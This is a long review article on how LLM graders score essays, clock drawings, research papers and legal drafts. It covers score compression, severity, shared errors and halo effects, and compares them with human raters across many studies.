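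One model can be harsh on some traits and lenient on others in the same essay. With the shorter prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored the ELLIPSE essays about a full point too low on grammar and on conventions such as spelling and punctuation, but only 0.12 points too low on cohesion. On DREsS, it scored language half a point too low and content slightly too high. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive errors of form when the message is clear. Averaging the scores over all traits would hide most of these differences.

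The model's scores were also less spread out than the human scores on every trait. Sometimes the gap is small enough that error in the human scores could explain it. On grammar with the shorter prompt, the model's spread was 0.78 of the human spread, which is what a perfectly accurate grader would produce if the human scores had a reliability of 0.61. With the full rubric, the ratio dropped to 0.54, which error could explain only if the reliability were about 0.29. The full rubric had the opposite effect on overall scores on ASAP 2.0, where it widened the spread.

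ELLIPSE also weakens the argument that compression reflects a disagreement about length. The model's scores correlated more strongly with length than the human scores did (0.33 against 0.18), but they were still less spread out.

### Clock drawings

Compression also appears in a medical task. In the clock drawing test, which screens for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing a given time and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) gave 597 drawings and a description of all six levels to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers chose about 100 drawings at each level, so the highest and lowest scores weren't rare, unlike in most essay collections.

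The models often gave a 1 to drawings that clinicians scored 0, and a 4 to drawings that clinicians scored 5. Clinicians' scores contain error too, so even an accurate grader would appear to do this a little. But the best image-recognition networks, which the researchers trained on clinicians' scores, produced a distribution of scores close to the clinicians' on the same drawings. This suggests that error in the clinicians' scores isn't the main cause.

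The usual summary figures did not show the problem. GPT-5's score was within one point of the clinician's on 92% of drawings, and the best of the trained networks matched that closely on 91%.

Severity varied much more between the models than compression did. A score of 3 or below indicates impairment. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5. GPT-5.4 flagged 55%, Claude 4 Sonnet 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%. Compression from 5 to 4 can't cause these errors, since both scores are above the cut-off.

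### Research papers

LLM reviewers of research papers tend to be lenient. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and a Llama and a Qwen model each averaged 7.9. The models' scores also varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0, compared with 1.9 for the human reviewers.

The leniency is far too large to be noise, but the narrow spread is weaker evidence. Reviewers often disagree about papers, and if the reliability of their scores were only 0.28, a perfectly accurate grader's scores would have the same spread as GPT-5's. For the same to be true of Llama and Qwen, the reliability would have to be below 0.2.

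Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) dealt with this problem in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* by using a separate human review to judge a paper's quality. They analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences and used word frequencies to estimate which texts people had written with an LLM's help.

LLM-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers in general, which made them appear to favour LLM-assisted papers, because those were more often weak. They scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but scored the rest only 0.25 points higher. The apparent favouritism disappeared when the researchers took paper quality into account.

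The researchers also had LLMs write complete reviews on their own. The scores in these reviews were severely compressed and barely separated good papers from bad ones. Reviews that people wrote with an LLM's help had this problem much less, so evidence about assisted reviewers probably understates it for fully automatic graders.

### Search results and a legal exam

Two other studies found strong leniency towards weak work, though neither can show how the same grader treats strong work. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open-weight models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to rate how relevant text passages were to search queries on a scale from 0 to 3. The models rated 45 to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors did and 5 to 12% lower.

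Most of the errors were mild. The models seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top score, but they often rated it somewhat relevant. A passage that deserves a 0 can't be scored too low, so the totals depend on the mix of passages, and we can't tell from them whether the models were also too hard on the best passages.

Yu and colleagues also showed the models pairs of passages in both possible orders. In 24 to 45% of pairs, the model's choice changed when the order did, and the researchers counted these pairs as ties. When a model made the same choice both times, it picked the better passage in 85 to 93% of cases. Besides overrating passages, then, the models had trouble telling them apart, but they seldom chose the worse one in both orders.

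The legal example is smaller and more extreme. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public contract disputes. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment. The official jury marked the drafts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass, and GPT-4o marked them separately using the jury's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

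| Author of the draft | Jury | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B | 8 | 85 |

The jury's marks for the three drafts span 29 points, while GPT-4o's span 5. GPT-4o marked the best draft 51 points above the jury's mark and the worst 77 points above, so it did not hold even failing drafts to the same standard. The largest difference was in the use of legal provisions, where the jury gave all three drafts 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave all three 28. For style and language, GPT-4o gave each draft 8 out of 10, and the jury gave them 7, 7 and 3.

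Three drafts are too few to show how LLMs grade legal work in general, and GPT-4o is an old model. The jury also knew that AI had written the drafts, which may have lowered its marks. But bias or error in the jury's marks would have to be enormous to explain gaps this large.

### Which findings are general?

Older studies reached opposite conclusions about whether LLM graders are harsh or lenient. Kundu and Barbosa found that ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama scored ASAP essays lower than human raters did. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five models, including GPT-4 and o1, with 37 German teachers on 20 school essays. The models tended to give higher scores than the teachers.

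Both results can be right, because LLM graders differ in whether they are severe or lenient. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the average difference from the human score ranged from −0.49 points for gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 12 of the 18 models were severe. Related models can differ too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost neutral, at −0.04.

The same model's severity can also change with the set of essays and the scoring format. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient grader of Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, but on the English ones it was about as harsh as Sonnet 4.6, the harshest grader in Portuguese. When the graders gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became harsher by up to 0.79 standard deviations and others more lenient by up to 0.41.

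Instructions also change how high LLMs score. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) reports that showing the model past scores and telling it to score lower brought its average closer to the human one but made its ranking of papers worse. Differences between research fields remained after a single correction was applied to all papers. LLM and human ratings also differ on tasks far from grading. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine LLMs with people who had rated hate speech and found systematic differences in severity and in how they used the rating scale.

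Some tendencies recur within a kind of task. For example, LLM graders are often harsh about learners' grammar and generous towards research papers. But these tendencies poorly predict how severe a grader will be on a new task, so users need to measure severity with the model, rubric and type of submission they intend to use.

Compression is more general, appearing in all 18 open-weight models on ASAP 2.0, all 11 graders on two of the older ASAP sets, and all four models that scored clock drawings. The exceptions, ASAP sets 2 and 8, involve different essays and rubrics, not a better model. Switching models may therefore change a grader's average severity greatly but leave much of the compression. In Rangel and Davalos's study, Kimi-K2.6's average score was only 0.01 points from the human average, but it compressed its scores like the other models.

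## Why do scores bunch together when quality does not?

A grader's scores can bunch in the middle of the scale, which is called score compression, or at the top. Bunching at the top may be leniency, where weak work scores so high that the scale has no room to place strong work above it.

Researchers have evidence on several possible causes. Expressing an assessment as a whole number produces ties and sometimes compresses the scores. A grader overrates models weaker than itself because it shares some of their mistakes, and it underrates stronger ones because its own ability is limited. In a study of German law, most graders were more lenient with model-written text. None of this fully explains why graders compress their scores for human-written essays, and the remaining explanations are conjecture.

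### From assessment to number

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including the digits. Suppose a grader with a scale from 1 to 5 assigns these probabilities to two essays:

| | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 10% | 55% | 35% | 3.25 |
| Essay B | 5% | 50% | 45% | 3.40 |

The probabilities slightly favour B, but 3 is the most probable score for both essays, so they tie at temperature zero. If the model samples each score from these probabilities, the essays tie 44% of the time and A scores higher 22% of the time. Only the unrounded average reliably preserves the difference, since the essays also tie if the user rounds the averages.

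Averaging can itself compress scores, though. Suppose a grader assigns an excellent essay a 45% probability of a 5, 35% of a 4 and 20% of a 3. The most probable score is 5, but the probability-weighted average is 4.25, which rounds to 4. Any uncertainty about a top essay lowers its average, because there is no score above 5 to balance the lower ones. Uncertainty about a very weak essay raises its average, because there is no score below the minimum.

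LLM graders often give two answers the same score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, took 5,000 prompts with two answers each, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve models scored every answer on its own, ten times each. Depending on the grader, the two answers tied in 42 to 69% of pairs on a 1–5 scale and 23 to 48% on a 1–10 scale.

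A finer scale helps only if the grader has detected a difference. On the ten-point scale, Llama 3 70B ranked 61% of pairs correctly, up from 50% on the five-point scale, and 12% wrongly, up from 7%, so the five-point scale had hidden some real distinctions. For InternLM2.5 20B, the correct share rose by 17 points and the wrong share by 18, about what breaking ties at random would produce.

Scores also clustered near the top. Preferred answers often averaged above 8 on the ten-point scale, and some graders gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong in isolation. Many may actually be strong, since GPT-4's preference shows only which answer is better, not how good either is. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that the graders separate answers poorly than that they are lenient.

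Using the unrounded average broke many ties correctly. Across ten sets of answer pairs, average accuracy rose to 80% for both Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, from 74% and 76% respectively when the researchers used ten-point scores and broke ties at random. But the correlation with reference scores hardly changed, staying at 0.59 for Phi-4 and going from 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama. Llama's averages also remained close together, though a user could rescale them to spread them out.

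*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that scores based on the full set of probabilities usually beat a single written score. The best scale range varied with the grader and the dataset.

The probabilities can be unreliable. With Qwen3 14B, using the unrounded average lowered accuracy on the answer pairs from 74% to 64%. Another option is to ask the model whether an answer is good and use its probability of "yes" as the score. This ranked pairs about as well as the ten-point scale, but most scores bunched near 0 or 1.

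Where scores bunch also depends on the model. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, had four models score the same candidate solutions from 1 to 10. The two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, scored most solutions near 10, while OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. The solutions and the scale were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Different prompts shifted the GPT-OSS scores up or down but barely changed how the solutions ranked, with rank correlations above 0.9.

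### Information that the score leaves out

If a model loses information when it produces a number, its internal state just before that point should predict quality better than the score does. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, using versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters. The models graded 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval collection. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The model's score was its weighted average, rounded to a whole number, and the reference score was the median expert rating.

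The internal state is a list of more than 5,000 numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder translates this list into a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. For each criterion, the researchers selected the 42 to 87 features whose activity best distinguished summaries that experts rated highly from the rest. They then used 1,280 summaries to train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the expert rating from those features, and tested it on the other 320.

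The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like QWK, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Criterion | Gemma 3's score | Probe on Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5's score | Probe on Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

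The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, though its small lead on relevance could be chance. Unlike the graders, it also had the advantage of learning from expert ratings.

The fluency results show how much this advantage matters. The median expert rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but both models usually gave lower scores, possibly because the rubric penalised capitalisation errors and the summaries were entirely in lower case. The models' unrounded scores still had a weak positive rank correlation with the expert ratings (0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5). Much of the disagreement was therefore about severity, which a user can correct without access to the model's internals. When the researchers trained a predictor on only the probabilities of the five scores, agreement on fluency rose to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5, closing 82% and 71% of the gap between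 score and probe.

The probe still beat the best method based on the model's output in seven of the eight cases. Some information about quality is apparently missing from the output probabilities, so keeping the unrounded average would not recover it. Replacing the rounded average with the most probable score did not help either. Agreement changed by no more than 0.005 on three criteria and fell on fluency.

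These results make it plausible that graders compress scores while producing the number, but they don't prove it, because Haldar and colleagues compared how well scores and probes agreed with the experts, not how far apart each placed weak and strong summaries.

More features tracked bad summaries than good ones, again in seven of the eight cases. For consistency, Gemma 3 had 66 features for bad summaries and 21 for good ones. This suggests that the models detect faults internally, but much of the imbalance may be statistical. Experts rated about 90% of the summaries highly for consistency and fluency, which makes it easier for a feature that tracks bad summaries to pass the selection test. On coherence, where the ratings split almost evenly, Gemma 3's counts were 40 and 34, and Qwen 3.5 had more features for good summaries than for bad ones. The definitions of the other three criteria also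 specify what raters should penalise, which may add to the imbalance.

The study has other limits. It covers two models of similar size, one layer of each, and summaries from systems that predate current LLMs. Summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and the test set. The features may also contain information that the model doesn't use when scoring. Published descriptions of Gemma 3's selected features mostly concern numbers, code and other topics unrelated to writing quality. But simple properties of the text don't explain the probe's success, since a predictor based on 13 of them, including length and punctuation, reached at most 0.14.

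### Mistakes that the grader shares

A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own idea of the right answer, which may be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

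The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. A marked model gains a point whenever it makes the same mistake as the grader, and loses one whenever it is right and the grader is wrong:

error in measured accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the marked model gets right

Suppose the grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks two models, one weaker than itself and one stronger.

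| Number of questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 75 |
| Only the marked model right | 5 | 15 |
| Only the grader right | 35 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the grader | 54% | 78% |

The grader shrinks a 40-point difference to 24 points. If the two models' wrong answers matched the grader's only by chance, the weaker model would gain nothing, because the 5 wrong answers the grader accepted would offset the 5 correct answers it rejected. The stronger model would still lose about 13 points. Gaps in the grader's knowledge are therefore enough to make it underrate the stronger model, but it overrates the weaker model only if they share mistakes more often than chance.

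Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models. Graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones. This compresses the scores of different models towards a point that depends on the grader's ability and need not be the middle of the scale. A grader will tend to be lenient with every model it marks if it is more accurate than all of them, and severe if it is less accurate than all of them.

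In the example, the grader also accepts wrong answers at different rates for the two models, 18% for the weaker one (9 of 50) and 30% for the stronger one (3 of 10). The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are on questions the grader also gets wrong. If this happens in practice, graders will catch a smaller share of strong models' mistakes.

Shared errors may affect ratings too. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated with one another at roughly 0.65. Errors in the human ratings could explain part of this correlation, since each one shifts every model's deviation in the same direction.

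Multiple-choice marking is a simplified case. A grader that reads a worked solution might catch a mistake it would have made itself, and a grader with a reference answer doesn't have to rely on its own. Essays usually have no single right answer, so the idea that shared mistakes affect their scores is conjecture. This might happen when an essay contains a false claim that the grader also treats as true.

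### Text written by people and by models

Graders can also behave differently depending on who or what wrote the submission. *BenGER*, the German law benchmark, tested this on 45 solutions to 15 legal cases. People wrote 15 without AI and 15 with its help, and LLMs wrote the other 15. Three human reviewers and six LLM graders marked each solution out of 100 without knowing its origin.

The main test was whether an LLM grader could stand in for a human reviewer. It left out each of the five reviewers in turn and checked whether the LLM's scores or that reviewer's were closer to the other four reviewers' scores. The LLM won a comparison if the data ruled out the human being closer at least 15 percentage points more often than the LLM. To pass, the LLM had to win against at least half of the reviewers.

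GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers and passed on the human-written solutions, including those written with AI help, but won against none on the model-written solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 won against three reviewers on the first group and one on the second. The other four graders failed on both groups.

The table shows how far each grader's scores were above or below the reviewers' on average. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest system averages in a larger set of answers to the same cases by 12 LLM systems.

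| Grader | Average difference, human-written | Average difference, model-written | Range of system averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | 30 |

Five of the six graders were more lenient with model-written solutions, by 3 to 11 points. Lenient graders didn't always bunch their scores together. Gemini was the most lenient, yet it placed the best and worst systems furthest apart. GPT-5.4-mini was almost neutral on average but had one of the narrowest ranges. The human reviewers didn't mark the larger set, so the correct range is unknown.

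The graders also failed the test for different reasons. Gemini consistently scored model-written solutions too high, and its errors had the smallest standard deviation, 8.4 points. Subtracting 18 points from each score would remove much of its error. GPT-5.4-mini's errors averaged almost zero but had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so adding or subtracting a constant would not help.

These results are uncertain because there were only 15 model-written solutions. Each reviewer marked between 7 and 11 of them, which gave the graders little chance of a statistically clear win. Opus 4.7 was at least as close as one reviewer on 78% of the solutions that reviewer had marked, and even this didn't count as a win. The passes on human-written solutions are also uncertain, because the confidence intervals include failing results. But sample size probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5.4-mini's decline,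 since its average chance of being at least as close as the reviewer it replaced fell from 62% to 41%.

Whether a person or an LLM wrote the work may affect grading differently depending on the task. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found the opposite in school mathematics, where graders were less accurate on students' solutions than on LLMs' solutions. Perhaps graders follow familiar, model-like reasoning more easily but also give fluent model-written text too much credit. Which effect is stronger could then differ between a mathematical solution and a legal opinion.

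### Compression in essays and drawings

AI-written text can't explain the compression in school essay scores, because people wrote the essays. Averaging can't explain it either, at least in the studies by Rangel and Davalos and by Sunkavalli, which used the models' written scores without averaging them. Scoring in whole numbers creates ties, but that alone doesn't make a grader give the best essays a 4 instead of a 6.

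GPT-5 still compressed its scores for the clock drawings after Zhang and colleagues showed it what work at each level looks like. The rubric already described all six levels, and they added 30 scored drawings, five at each level. The compression also persisted in a separate version where they removed the clinical terms from the prompt, in case the medical setting was the cause. Randomness wasn't responsible, since the models ran at temperature zero.

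The image-recognition networks, which largely avoided compression, were trained on tens of thousands of drawings scored by clinicians. Training on that scale may teach a model how clinicians distinguish a 4 from a 5, and 30 examples in a prompt may be too few to teach this. But the networks also differ from LLMs in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Another conjecture is that LLM graders hedge. A grader with an imperfect impression of an essay minimizes its average squared error by moving its score towards the mean. For example, if the impression has a reliability of 0.7 and essays average 3, regression to the mean makes 4.4 the best score for an essay that looks like a 5. LLMs may have learned to do something similar in training, or they may have copied human raters' reluctance to use extreme scores.

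Hedging could also explain why scores bunch in the middle for school essays and near the top for chatbot answers, if graders expect most chatbot answers to be good. If hedging is the cause, a grader should compress scores more when it is less certain. Researchers could test this by comparing essays of similar quality, some with the model's probability concentrated on a few scores and others with it spread across many.

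## Do LLM graders share the halo and contrast effects of human markers?

A human marker who likes an essay may score it too high on everything, including spelling, which is called the halo effect. The same marker may also show a contrast effect, giving an average essay a lower score after a brilliant one than after a poor one. LLM graders show signs of the halo effect, but researchers haven't established that it is stronger in them than in trained people. The contrast effect can't arise when an LLM grades each submission in a separate call, but it could when several submissions share a prompt.

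### Halo in human raters

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and Thorndike found the correlations between these ratings "too high and too even". For one group of three raters, ratings of physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike concluded that the officers thought of each man as good or inferior in general and let that feeling influence the separate ratings.

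Nisbett and Wilson (1977) produced the effect experimentally in *The Halo Effect*. Students watched a recorded interview in which a college instructor with a European accent was either warm or cold. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were the same in both versions, but students who saw the warm one tended to find them appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. The students generally denied that their liking for the instructor had influenced these ratings.

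*Ubiquitous Halo* (Cooper, 1981), a review, distinguishes two reasons why ratings on different criteria rise and fall together. One is true halo, where the qualities really do go together. For example, people who organise an argument well often have good grammar too. The other is illusory halo, which the rater adds, for instance when a rater who has seen too little of someone's work fills the gaps with a general impression.

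Agreement between raters doesn't rule out illusory halo, since two people can form the same impression. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed but still showed halo. The paper also cites evidence that the order of the criteria affects the amount of halo.

### Why raw correlations can't settle the question

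The simplest test for halo is to correlate a grader's scores on two criteria. To see why it fails, suppose that each score is the sum of the submission's true quality on that criterion, an undeserved general impression that affects both criteria equally, and random error. If true quality has a variance of 1 on each criterion, then:

raw correlation = (true correlation + variance of impression) ÷ (1 + variance of impression + variance of error)

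Three very different situations give the same result.

| | True correlation | Variance of impression | Variance of error | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate grader, related qualities | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Strong illusory halo, mostly separate qualities | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Careless grader, nearly identical qualities | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Random error lowers the correlation between a grader's scores for different competencies, so a more careful grader can appear to have more halo. In Sunkavalli's audit of 12 LLM essay graders, the raw correlations between the five competencies on the Portuguese essays averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the grader, compared with 0.64 in the human scores. We can't tell from these correlations alone whether the LLM or human scores contain illusory halo.

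Other simple measures have the same weakness. *Beyond reliability*, a study of people who rated performances in simulation exercises, notes that there is no standard way to calculate halo. It looks at the spread of the scores a rater gives to one performance. A narrow spread may indicate halo, but it may also mean the performance was equally good throughout.

### Residual halo

Sunkavalli removes each essay's overall quality from the scores and correlates what is left. The first step is to fit a many-facet Rasch model, which describes the chance that a grader gives one score instead of the score just below it:

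log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = essay quality − grader severity − criterion difficulty − difficulty of step k

Sunkavalli's version adds a term for repeated gradings. The model uses all the graders' scores to estimate each essay's quality, each grader's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then uses these estimates to calculate the expected score in each case.

The next step is to subtract the expected score from the actual one, which gives the residual. Suppose the model predicts that a grader will give an essay 128, 120, 112, 120 and 104 on the five Portuguese competencies, each marked out of 200. The grader gives 160 on the first four and 120 on the last, so the residuals are +32, +40, +48, +40 and +16. All are positive, even though the expected scores already account for a good essay, a lenient grader and easy criteria.

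One essay is weak evidence, but the pattern may recur, with all five residuals positive on some essays and all five negative on others. Sunkavalli divides each residual by the spread the model predicts, correlates the residuals for every pair of competencies across essays, and averages the ten correlations to get the grader's residual halo. A residual halo of zero means a surprisingly high score on one competency doesn't predict a surprisingly high score on another.

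Accurate grading can also produce a positive value. The model estimates a single quality for each essay from everyone's scores, so residual halo includes any disagreement with the other graders about how good the essay is overall. If one grader correctly notices that an essay is excellent and the rest miss it, that grader's residuals will all be positive. Using a single quality is also a simplification, because if content and language are partly separate abilities, even perfectly accurate scores will leave correlated residuals.

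### Two comparisons with opposite results

The audit's planned comparison suggested that LLM graders have at least as much halo as trained people. The 12 graders had an average residual halo of 0.26 on the Portuguese essays. Those essays have only pooled human scores, so the human figures came from two of the English ASAP sets. Human halo was 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8, with a pooled value of 0.148. The graders' average was just over 0.11 above that pooled value, narrowly exceeding the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. Five of the 12 graders exceeded the margin individually.

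Residual halo was between 0.15 and 0.22 for the six Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick, 0.38 for Nova Pro, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. The human scores for the same Portuguese essays had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than every LLM grader except Nova 2 Lite, but the human evaluators are undocumented.

This comparison mixed languages, rubrics and essays, so Sunkavalli had 11 of the LLMs score the criteria on ASAP sets 7 and 8. Sunkavalli then fitted one statistical model per set to the LLM and human scores together, and the result went in the opposite direction.

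| Residual halo | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM graders, range | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |
| LLM graders, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Two human raters, fitted with the LLMs | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| Same human raters, fitted alone | 0.00–0.07 | 0.26 |

On set 7, no LLM grader showed more halo than either person. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B fell between the two people, and the other LLM graders were below both. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the planned comparison and concludes that there is no credible evidence that LLM graders show more halo than trained raters.

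The last two rows of the table show why this doesn't settle the matter. The human raters' scores were the same in both calculations, but their apparent halo on set 7 rose from almost nothing to 0.36 or more because the estimate of each essay's quality changed. When the model uses only two people's scores, each person supplies half the evidence about quality, so much of their general impression is absorbed into the estimate and disappears from the residuals. Adding 11 LLMs cuts each person's share to a thirteenth, so more of that impression stays in the residuals.

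A simplified calculation shows the size of this effect. Let H be the variance of a rater's personal impression of an essay and E the variance of random error on each criterion. If J raters score D criteria, and the model estimates quality by averaging all their scores, then:

residual halo = [H(1 − 1/J) − E/(JD)] ÷ [H(1 − 1/J) + E(1 − 1/(JD))]

With H = 0.5, E = 1 and four criteria, going from two raters to thirteen raises the result from 0.11 to 0.31 without any change in how anyone scores. The number of raters probably doesn't explain the whole rise on set 7, because a value of about 0.41 with thirteen raters would imply about 0.21 with two.

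The rest may come from opinions that people share but LLMs don't. Suppose both human raters prefer long essays and the LLMs don't. A statistical model fitted only to the human scores counts that preference as part of essay quality, but one fitted to eleven LLMs and two people leaves most of it in the human residuals. The joint comparison may therefore exaggerate human halo and understate halo in LLMs that share an impression. The same problem could have led to understated halo in the Claude models on the Portuguese essays, since they made up half the panel.

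Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved for two reasons. First, the values depend heavily on how the model is fitted, as the human figures show. Second, Sunkavalli had not planned the decisive check and ran it only after an independent reviewer criticised the original comparison. Sunkavalli acknowledges that the opposite result might not have prompted a check. A fair test would need a plan registered in advance, with people and LLMs scoring the same essays on the same rubric.

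At least some of the halo in LLM graders is illusory, however they compare with people. Scoring each competency in a separate call cut the median halo among six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so the drop can't reflect a change in how related their real qualities are.

### Criteria that collapse and verdicts that depart from them

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for a similar problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark. It contains 500 difficult user questions, and an LLM grader compares each chatbot's answer with a baseline model's. They told four graders to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, to keep these criteria separate, and then to give an overall verdict. The graders were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

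The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because five supposedly distinct criteria behave almost like one. The five scores carried little separate information in this benchmark, but the raw correlations don't show how much of the overlap the graders added, because strong chatbots tend to be better than weak ones in several ways at once.

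The researchers also tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the criteria. They predicted each verdict from its five criterion scores:

overall verdict = constant + (weight 1 × correctness) + … + (weight 5 × style) + unexplained part

They estimated the weights from the data, so a grader was not penalized for valuing correctness far above style. They also tried a more flexible version with squared scores and products of scores. Much of the variation in the verdicts still remained unexplained.

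| Grader | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The criterion scores explained the overall verdict poorly, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Halo can't account for this, because if a general impression determined all the scores, the verdict would be easy to predict from any of them. The graders may have used considerations outside the rubric, or the verdicts may have been noisy. Failures to extract an answer also add some noise, because the researchers recorded those cases as "no preference". Chehbouni and colleagues cite earlier research with compatible findings that LLM graders often interpret criteria in their own way and give them unequal importance.

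Feuer and colleagues also had the graders score one criterion at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the chatbots stayed in much the same order. The researchers conclude that scoring the criteria together didn't cause the problems. But the stable order is weak evidence about halo, because scoring criteria separately could reduce halo within individual answers without changing how the chatbots rank on average.

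More specific criteria may leave less room for a general impression. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash marked four mathematics exams against 94 concrete criteria. It awarded each criterion to between 3.4% and 92.7% of students. In one question, the criteria for an independent part came after a harder step, and the rates followed the difficulty of each part instead of falling steadily through the question. Gemini therefore didn't merge the criteria into a few coarse ones. But these rates are averages over students, so a neat start could still have earned a student undeserved marks later.

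### When the human scores contain halo

A grader that shows a halo effect can look more accurate if the reference scores show one too. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Eighty raters had given every essay an overall score and then scored it on ten criteria. The researchers kept the 12 most consistent raters and combined their scores, adjusting for how harshly each one marked.

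In these reference scores, overall quality was nearly indistinguishable from the separate criteria. Its rank correlation was 0.99 with complexity of language and 0.98 with both logicality and willingness to communicate. Averaging the scores of 12 raters removes much of their random error but keeps any halo effect they share. The raters gave the overall score first, which may have encouraged that effect.

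The researchers asked three LLMs to score each criterion in a separate call and to give an overall score. The table shows how well both kinds of score tracked the reference scores for two criteria. The human row simulates ordinary marking by using one randomly chosen rater for each essay.

| Grader | Complexity, from criterion score | Complexity, from overall score | Willingness, from criterion score | Willingness, from overall score |
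|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| One human rater | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

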